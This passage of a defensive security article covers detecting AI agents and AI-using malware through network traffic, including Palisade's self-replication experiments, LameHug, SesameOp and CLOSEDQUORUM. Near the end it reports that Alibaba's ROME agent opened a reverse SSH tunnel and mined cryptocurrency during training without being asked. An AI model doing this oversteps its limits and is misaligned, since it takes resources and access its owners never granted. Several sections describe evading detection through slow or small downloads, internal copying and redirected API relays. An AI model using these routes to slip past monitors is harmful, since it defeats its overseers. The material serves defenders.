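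4. The program puts the chunks in order and joins them together.

In the documentation's examples, the data comes from `transfer.xethub.hf.co`. A lookup of that name is a better sign of a download than a lookup of `huggingface.co`, because someone only reading about a model on the website has little reason to contact the transfer server.

In flow records, a 16 GB weight file may appear as several parallel connections of a few gigabytes each, so a rule that flags only single connections of more than 10 GB could miss the whole model. Adding up everything a machine receives from the same domain in a day is safer. Older download programs receive one web address for each file, so their downloads are more likely to appear as single large connections.

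TLS hides the model's name, but the total download size is a hint. A 54 GB download would match a 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, though it would also match many other files. The download can also be smaller than the model, because the program needs to download repeated chunks only once and may already have some chunks on disk.

The transfer might not even be a model, since Hugging Face also hosts datasets and small applications. Recognising the download protocol wouldn't confirm that it is one either, because the IETF draft specification *XET* (2025) describes the protocol as suitable for any large file.

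An agent can also avoid Hugging Face. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* links to a second hosting site, ModelScope, and an attacker can put a copy of any open-weight model on a rented server. A rule based on download volume would still detect a download from the rented server, which a list of hosting sites would miss.

### Which large downloads deserve attention

Plenty of harmless transfers are just as large:

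| Transfer | What can identify it |
|---|---|
| Container image (a package of ready-to-run software) | it comes from a known software registry, and other machines often fetch the same one |
| Restored backup | it comes from the backup server, and someone should have a record of the restoration; routine backups go in the other direction |
| System update or game | it comes from the vendor, and many machines usually download it in the same week |
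| Authorised AI work | nothing in the traffic; somebody has to ask the owner or check a record |

The defender should check which machine fetched the file and whether that machine's role explains the download. If a laptop in the accounts department receives 15 GB from Hugging Face's transfer server, the user may be trying out a model, but the defender should call to check. If a web server that normally receives 200 MB a day downloads that much at three in the morning, the defender should treat it as a possible break-in.

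To apply this test, the organisation needs an inventory of each machine's role and owner. The inventory should also record which machines have powerful graphics processors. A large model needs suitable hardware, while a miner can earn a little on almost any laptop, so a defender looking for model downloads can start with far fewer machines than one looking for miners.

Large model downloads are normal on the machines that would be most useful to an agent, so checking whether a download fits the machine's role works least well there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that such transfers are routine in AI infrastructure. An intruder who takes over a researcher's graphics server and downloads a popular model may produce the same flow records as the researcher did the week before.

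An organisation can make a download of model weights stand out by keeping approved models in an internal store. Only the store may contact hosting sites, and the other AI machines copy their weights from it. A GPU server that fetches 60 GB directly from the internet breaks this rule, and an allow-list of destinations can block it. Researchers may dislike having to wait for someone to add each new model to the store.

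An attacker can also stay below a volume threshold by downloading slowly. A 60 GB download spread over 30 days is 2 GB a day, or an average of 185 kilobits per second. Comparing each machine with its own past traffic might catch this on a quiet web server but not on a busy graphics server. But the download then takes a month, and the owner may discover the break-in some other way during that time.

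Downloading a smaller model is a quicker way to stay under the threshold. A model with 7 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each is 3.5 GB, and 爱范儿 notes that a Mac mini can run models of this size. Lowering the threshold to 3 GB would catch this download but would also flag many updates. A model this small would probably make a poor agent for now, but Air and colleagues expect capable models to keep shrinking.

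### An experiment in which agents copied models

Air and colleagues, from the research group Palisade, instructed AI agents to break into deliberately vulnerable servers and install a working copy of a model there. The largest model the agents copied was about 119 GB. The agents chose their own methods, usually sending the weights straight from one machine to the other over SSH with common copying tools such as `rsync` and `scp`, and sometimes downloading them from Hugging Face.

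Each complete replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues don't report the transfer time separately, but moving 119 GB within an hour requires an average of at least 264 Mbps.

In one test, an agent with a 27-billion-parameter model started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. Each copy's weights would have been 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

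From the steps that Air and colleagues describe, a sensor beside the American machine should have recorded roughly this:

1. The Canadian machine connects to the American machine's website on port 80 and sends it unusual requests.
2. The Canadian machine logs in over SSH, on port 22, and sends tens of gigabytes.
3. The American machine gets the software it needs to run the model, probably from the internet.
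4. It contacts the website on the Finnish machine, logs in there over SSH and sends out about as much data as it received.

A defender who examines only the connections a server opens would miss the second step, and a firewall that restricts only those connections wouldn't stop it, because the Canadian machine opened the connection that carried the weights. Limiting which addresses can log in over SSH would have been more effective.

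The fourth step is the most suspicious, because web servers send data to many visitors, usually in small amounts, and have little reason to send 54 GB over SSH to an unfamiliar address. An outbound allow-list could stop the server from passing the model on.

Air and colleagues list large transfers, network scanning, unusual use of graphics processors and new model-serving programs as signs of replication. They did not test a detector, so they give no recall or false-positive rate for any of these signs. MineShark's developers, by contrast, had ten months of results from live traffic. The case for monitoring large transfers rests mostly on arithmetic. A defender can use it to work out that a transfer is visible, but not how many harmless transfers they would have to investigate.

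An organisation can roughly test whether it would detect a download of model weights by copying a 60 GB dummy file to a test server by each of the likely routes and checking whether an alert appears. It can also count how many other machines exceed the alert threshold that week. A person can look into five machines, but if there are 500, the threshold or the list of expected downloads needs more work.

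### Copies inside the network

Most of Palisade's tests ran in two containers on the same server, so the weights never left that server and a sensor at a gateway would not have recorded the copying. Such a sensor would also miss an intruder moving weights between machines inside an organisation.

An attacker who controls 20 GPU servers on one network can download a 60 GB model once and copy it to the other 19. The gateway records only the 60 GB download, because the other 1.14 TB crosses the internal network. On a 10 Gbps internal link, each copy takes as little as 48 seconds.

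Flow records from internal switches can reveal these copies. In a cloud, the provider's flow logs can too, because they record traffic at each virtual machine's network connection. But internal networks carry a lot of legitimate bulk traffic, such as backups and copies between storage servers, so a volume threshold alone would raise many false alarms. A large transfer between two machines that have never exchanged data is more informative, especially if it uses SSH and neither machine is a storage server.

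Shared storage makes the download of weights harder to detect. If 20 servers read their files from the same network drive, an intruder can save the weights there once and load them on any of the servers. The flow records then show only a server reading from its usual drive.

### Weights already on the machine

An intruder who breaks into an AI server may find a suitable model already installed and not need to download one. The model may even be running already. Many organisations run a model on one server and let other machines send it requests, so an agent elsewhere on the network could use the model if the service has no password or the intruder has stolen one. These requests are mostly text and may be only a few kilobytes each.

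Rules about large downloads can't detect this. The model service's logs might show requests from an unfamiliar machine or at unusual hours. The server's owner might also notice that the graphics processors are busy when nobody has scheduled any work.

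## Detecting an AI agent's calls to external services

An intruder can avoid downloading model weights to a compromised machine by running the model elsewhere. The compromised machine then runs only a small program, which sends the model a description of its task, receives a command, runs it and sends back the result. The model may run behind a model API, which is an online service that runs AI models, or on a server that the intruder rents.

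An agent that calls a model through an external API needs no graphics processor, so it can run on almost any machine that a miner could use. Like a miner, it has to keep contacting a server for as long as it works. But few people on an office network have reason to contact a mining pool, whereas employees' software may contact model APIs all day.

### Routes to a model

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) look for AI agents that employees run without their company's approval. An intruder's agent can reach a model by the same routes as these agents, and some of those routes resemble the ways a miner reaches a pool.

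| Route | Name a sensor may record | Closest equivalent in mining |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider's own API | the provider's | public pool |
| An aggregator, which resells many companies' models | the aggregator's | none |
| A relay, which passes requests to a provider | any name the operator chose | mining proxy |
| A model on a rented server | any name the attacker chose | private pool |

Most agent software lets its user change where it sends requests by editing one setting. An intruder can redirect the agent's requests to a relay by changing `OPENAI_BASE_URL`, without modifying the program. The changed setting is a clue, but only someone examining the machine can see it.

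A defender can check DNS lookups against a list of AI services, as with mining pools. Canale and Soulis's list has 184 entries, including 50 for model providers, 25 for aggregators and seven for publicly known relays. It won't include a relay that an attacker has just set up. Even the entries for large providers need updating. An earlier version of the list lacked the IPv6 addresses of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

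### What the traffic looks like

Calls to the model are only part of an agent's traffic. Depending on its task, it may also use several other services.

| Activity | What a sensor can record | Harmless traffic it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model what to do | the service's name or address; the size and time of each request and answer | a chatbot or coding assistant |
| Reading web pages | the sites' names | browsing |
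| Fetching code | the code host's name and the amount downloaded | programming work, software updates |
| Sending email | the mail service's name and the size of each message | office email |
| Paying for something | the payment company's name | an online purchase |

TLS hides the prompt, the answer, the API key (the secret code that identifies the customer's account) and the model's name. Most programs still send the server's name unencrypted. A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides that name too, but the DNS lookup or the IP address may still reveal the server.

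IP addresses identify AI services less reliably than mining pools, because many AI services share addresses with unrelated websites through content-delivery networks. To distinguish the services from those websites, Canale and Soulis's program reads the domain names that a Windows computer has recently looked up, which the computer keeps for only one to five minutes. An organisation's own DNS log keeps them much longer, provided that the computer uses the organisation's resolver.

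The volume can be a better clue. A model usually doesn't remember earlier requests, so the agent's program sends the whole history again each time. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an AI agent called ROME, describes requests of this kind. If each step adds *s* kilobytes to the history, then after *n* steps:

total sent = s × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

Suppose an agent resends its full history at each step, and each step adds 8 KB, or roughly 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). After 100 steps, the machine has sent about 40 MB, compared with about 1 MB a day for a typical miner. The model's replies are usually much shorter, so the machine sends far more than it receives, the reverse of web browsing.

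The pattern does not always appear, because agents often shorten a long history and some services store the conversation so that the program sends only the new part. A developer's coding assistant produces the same growth, so the pattern may distinguish an agent from a web browser, but not an intruder's agent from an employee's.

### LameHug

LameHug was the first known malware to query a language model as part of an attack, according to MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026). It called Hugging Face's API, which ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

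Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, discovered LAMEHUG through reports of suspicious emails, not through that traffic. It received the reports on 10 July 2025, according to The Hacker News' *CERT-UA discovers LAMEHUG malware* (2025). The emails impersonated ministry officials and carried the malware in an attached ZIP file. CERT-UA linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group, in an alert quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*.

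Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls LameHug PROMPTSTEAL and reproduces two of its prompts. The malware used one to get Windows commands that collect information about the computer in a text file, and the other to get commands that copy office documents into the same folder. It ran the commands the model returned and sent the results to the attacker's server. Because the prompts were fixed, the model generated the commands but did not set the goals, so LameHug was much less independent than a full agent.

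Google thinks the LameHug malware probably used stolen API keys. Hugging Face could have revoked those keys, leaving the malware with no commands to run, but Google doesn't report whether Hugging Face did.

### SesameOp

Malware can also use an AI service without running a model. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes a backdoor that exchanged messages with its operator through an OpenAI account. It used a feature for defining custom AI assistants, each with a name, a description and instructions:

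1. The backdoor checked whether the account already contained an entry for the infected computer. If not, it created one.
2. It read the list of assistants. The description `SLEEP` told it to wait, and `Payload` told it that a command was ready.
3. It fetched the encrypted command, deleted it from the account and ran it.
4. It posted the encrypted result and created a new assistant with the description `Result`, so that the operator knew to collect it.

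Microsoft's incident responders found SesameOp in July 2025, after the intruders had been in the network for several months. They searched for programming tools that were loading unusual libraries, then analysed the files they found. OpenAI disabled an API key and the associated account, which had made only limited API calls according to its review. Screening prompts for harmful requests would probably not have helped, because the commands were encrypted.

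A sensor at the gateway could have recorded the SesameOp backdoor's connections to `api.openai.com`, but not their purpose. Microsoft published a log search that lists every program contacting that address, along with the number of machines and days on which it did so. A program that contacts OpenAI from only one of 5,000 servers is worth investigating. But SesameOp ran inside another program, and the search would have shown that program's name. If that program was a programming tool, an analyst could easily have mistaken the traffic for a developer's AI assistant.

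### Other malware that calls AI services

Google's November 2025 report also describes PROMPTFLUX and QUIETVAULT. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers HONESTCUE in its February edition and PROMPTSPY in its May edition. Cisco Talos analysed CLOSEDQUORUM, and Capstone Technologies Group's *CLOSEDQUORUM and CAIRN Mark the First Reported Autonomous AI C2 Implant* summarises the findings.

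| Malware | Service it called | How researchers learned of the calls | What a provider could cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini, to rewrite the malware's code | analysis of samples | the key in its code; Google disabled the attacker's assets |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's machine; GitHub, to store stolen files | not reported | the victim's AI account; the GitHub repository |
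| HONESTCUE | Gemini, to write code; Discord, to host more malware | analysis of samples | the Gemini key; the files on Discord |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini, to operate an Android phone's screen | analysis of samples | the Gemini key; Google disabled the attacker's assets |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini, to choose the next action | analysis of samples | up to four keys |

(The November report has two more entries. PROMPTLOCK was a proof of concept for ransomware that has a model write its scripts, and FRUITSHELL contains text meant to mislead AI security tools.)

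These programs would be hard to notice by their AI traffic alone. One version of PROMPTFLUX requested new code from Gemini every hour, or 24 times a day, while a busy office might contact the same service thousands of times a day. QUIETVAULT would be even harder to notice because its requests come from a program that the machine's owner installed.

CLOSEDQUORUM comes closest to an agent that works without a human operator. It sends details of the infected computer to the models, counts their votes and carries out the winning action. But the models can only choose from four fixed actions, one of which does nothing in the version Cisco Talos examined. That version also contained dummy API keys, so it couldn't have worked, and Talos hasn't confirmed that anyone has deployed CLOSEDQUORUM. In October 2026, Talos reported that a different AI-integrated control framework, NIK C2, was in real use.

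None of these reports describes malware being discovered through its traffic to an AI service. That may be partly because of who writes them. Malware analysts work mainly from samples, and a company that blocks an odd connection to a model API has little reason to report it publicly. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) covers CAIRN, a free toolkit Talos has released for finding more such malware.

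### Revoking an API key compared with banning a wallet

Revoking an API key works much like banning a wallet at a mining pool. It cuts off every machine that uses the key, but only from one company's service, and it doesn't remove the malware.

A model provider usually has better evidence of misuse than a mining pool because it can read the prompts. A pool receives shares, which look the same whether or not the computer was hijacked. An Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the domain of its control server and an encryption key, and Google used these to disrupt the group's campaign. But malicious prompts can look innocent. One prompt from the HONESTCUE malware asks only for a short program that downloads a file and runs it, which many legitimate installers do.

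The owner of a stolen key has good reason to cooperate, since they are billed for the attacker's requests. But revoking the key also interrupts the owner's software until they replace the key. A banned wallet normally belongs to the attacker, so banning it doesn't interrupt the victim's software.

A new Monero wallet is free, but getting a new API key requires opening an account or stealing a key. Attackers have made both easier. Google's February report describes a thriving black market in stolen keys, and its May report describes automated systems that register new accounts and exploit free trials.

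The effect of revoking a key also depends on the malware. PROMPTFLUX has its key in its code, so the attacker would have to distribute a new version to replace it. PROMPTSPY can receive a new key from the attacker's server while running, so revoking one might interrupt it only briefly.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a rented server has no API key to revoke, although the hosting company could shut down the server. Google's February report suggests that few attackers had done this, because they struggled to develop their own models. For example, the criminal service Xanthorox advertised its own privately hosted AI but relied on Gemini and other commercial products. Google disabled the service's accounts. Such services may rely less on commercial products as open-weight models improve.

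### Recognising AI traffic under encryption

Model services usually stream an answer a few tokens at a time as the model generates it. Packet sizes can therefore reveal the lengths of the tokens, even under TLS. Weiss and colleagues, cited by Canale and Soulis, used those lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

*Whisper Leak* (2025), a Microsoft study, infers the topic of a user's prompt from the sequence of packet sizes and the intervals between packets. Its classifiers can work even when a service sends tokens in groups. The study tested 28 models.

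To reflect how rare a sensitive topic would be, the evaluation used a ratio of 10,000 other conversations to one on the target topic, which is a much harder test than one with balanced data. The attack identified 5–20% of the target conversations for many of the models, with no false alarms. But the other conversations were also with AI models, so the result doesn't show how well the method could find model traffic among other network traffic.

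Another method, AgentPrint, is designed to identify which AI agent someone is using. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how AgentPrint divides each connection into short time slices and calculates features from the encrypted packets in each slice. Canale and Soulis give its F1 score as 0.866.

That score probably overstates how well AgentPrint would detect an intruder's agent. Agents don't always behave distinctively, so the researchers chose prompts to bring out each one's habits. An intruder's agent would be carrying out the intruder's tasks, which might not bring out those habits. AgentPrint also examines the connection between a user and an agent (*Whose Agent Are You?*, 2026), whereas a gateway would record the connection between the agent's program and its model.

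*Whose Agent Are You?* is about distinguishing AI agents that browse the web. It mentions a detector by Jarad and Bicakci that uses JA4, a summary of how a program opens a TLS connection. The detector only separates bots from people, which could help a website's owner but would help much less on a company's server, where nearly all the traffic comes from automated programs.

Canale and Soulis also cite a large benchmark in which a classifier identified the model behind encrypted traffic with 97.7% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives each category equal weight, however rare it is. If one connection in a thousand belonged to an intruder, a classifier that found 97.7% of the intruder's connections and wrongly flagged 2.3% of all others would be right in only about 4% of its alerts.

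None of these results appears to come from months of alerts at a live gateway, as MineShark's do. A defender also can't confirm an alert by probing the server, because a reply would show that the server offers an AI model, and most such servers are legitimate.

### Programs that behave like agents

Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", a program that does the same things but contacts a service unrelated to AI. An agent might request a command from a model, run it and report back. A maintenance script might do the same with a company's task server, so a detector that ignores the destination has to flag both or neither.

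Canale and Soulis tested their program and two simple rules on one Windows computer. They used 12 imitation agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, and ran each one five times. The two rules looked for programs that had an outside connection and also ran system commands, and both flagged every harmless twin. Canale and Soulis's program also checks whether the connection leads to a known AI service. It flagged none of the twins and detected every agent in most of its runs.

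The test had more agents than harmless programs, so it can't show how many false alarms a real office would get. The detector checks the computer only at intervals, and a single check had about a one in three chance of catching an agent that worked on and off. The detector also missed agents that used an unlisted relay.

A gateway sensor can monitor traffic continuously, but it can't identify which program made a connection. Logs on the machine can. Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool, can record which program looked up each domain name and which programs it started. Canale and Soulis suggest an alert for any program that looks up an AI service and then opens a command shell, but they didn't test it, and a legitimate coding agent would also trigger it.

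The machine's role therefore matters here too. Splunk's *Analytics Story* describes traffic to Hugging Face like LameHug's as abnormal in most corporate networks. That assumption is still reasonable for a payroll database, but not for a developer's laptop. Canale and Soulis cite a survey of nearly 10,000 developers' computers, 43% of which had at least two AI coding tools in use.

An organisation can make unauthorised calls easier to recognise by sending all its AI requests through one gateway it runs. The firewall can then block every other machine from contacting known AI services. The gateway can also log prompts in readable form, so an intruder who used it would leave a much better record than encrypted packets provide. But the gateway becomes a valuable target, as Darktrace's customer discovered.

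### The mining alerts on ROME's training servers

Activity other than calls to a model may also draw attention to an agent. ROME's developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. According to *Let It Flow*, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including traffic "consistent with cryptomining-related activity" and attempts to reach internal systems.

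The developers first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a break-in or a badly configured firewall. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic occurred while the agent was running code. They saw in the logs that the agent had started these actions itself, although its tasks didn't require them.

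In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. The machine inside the network starts this kind of connection, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it, and someone outside can then use it to get in. The developers also found that the agent had used some of their graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency.

*Let It Flow* doesn't name the currency, pool or protocol, or give the amount of traffic, so it's unclear whether the firewall recognised a listed address, a Stratum message or something else. The paper also doesn't say whether the mining earned anything.

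The agent wasn't running on stolen hardware, but the firewall's alerts looked like those from a break-in, and only the record of the agent's commands revealed the cause. If a mining alert comes from a machine that runs AI agents, the responder should check the agents' command records as well as look for an intruder.

Monitoring calls to outside AI services would probably not have helped detect ROME, because during training a program intercepted its requests and passed them to the developers' own model servers.

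### Whether an agent is easier to stop than a miner

A miner needs only one kind of outside service, a mining pool, while an agent may need a model, a code host, an email account and a way to pay. Each service adds a connection that a defender can detect and an account that the provider can close. Neely (2026) points out in *When command and control moves into model APIs* that a provider can interrupt malware like CLOSEDQUORUM by refusing or rate-limiting its requests, or by closing its account.

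Suppose an agent can't work without five particular services, and each has a 10% chance of closing the agent's account in a given month. If the closures are independent, the agent has a 41% chance of losing at least one service that month.

However, an agent can often replace one service with another. CLOSEDQUORUM, for example, can continue without one of its four models, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). If an agent needs only one of four model providers, and each has a 50% chance of cutting it off, the chance of losing all four is about 6%. The true chance may be higher, because providers can warn each other about an attacker.

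Which argument is stronger probably depends on the machine. A server with a short allow-list can't reach any of the four providers, so backup providers don't help the agent. On a developer's laptop, all four may be normal destinations, and the defender may have to look for the agent's other activities. LameHug sent stolen documents to the attacker's server, and ROME's agent tried to reach internal systems. A developer's AI assistant would have little reason to do either.
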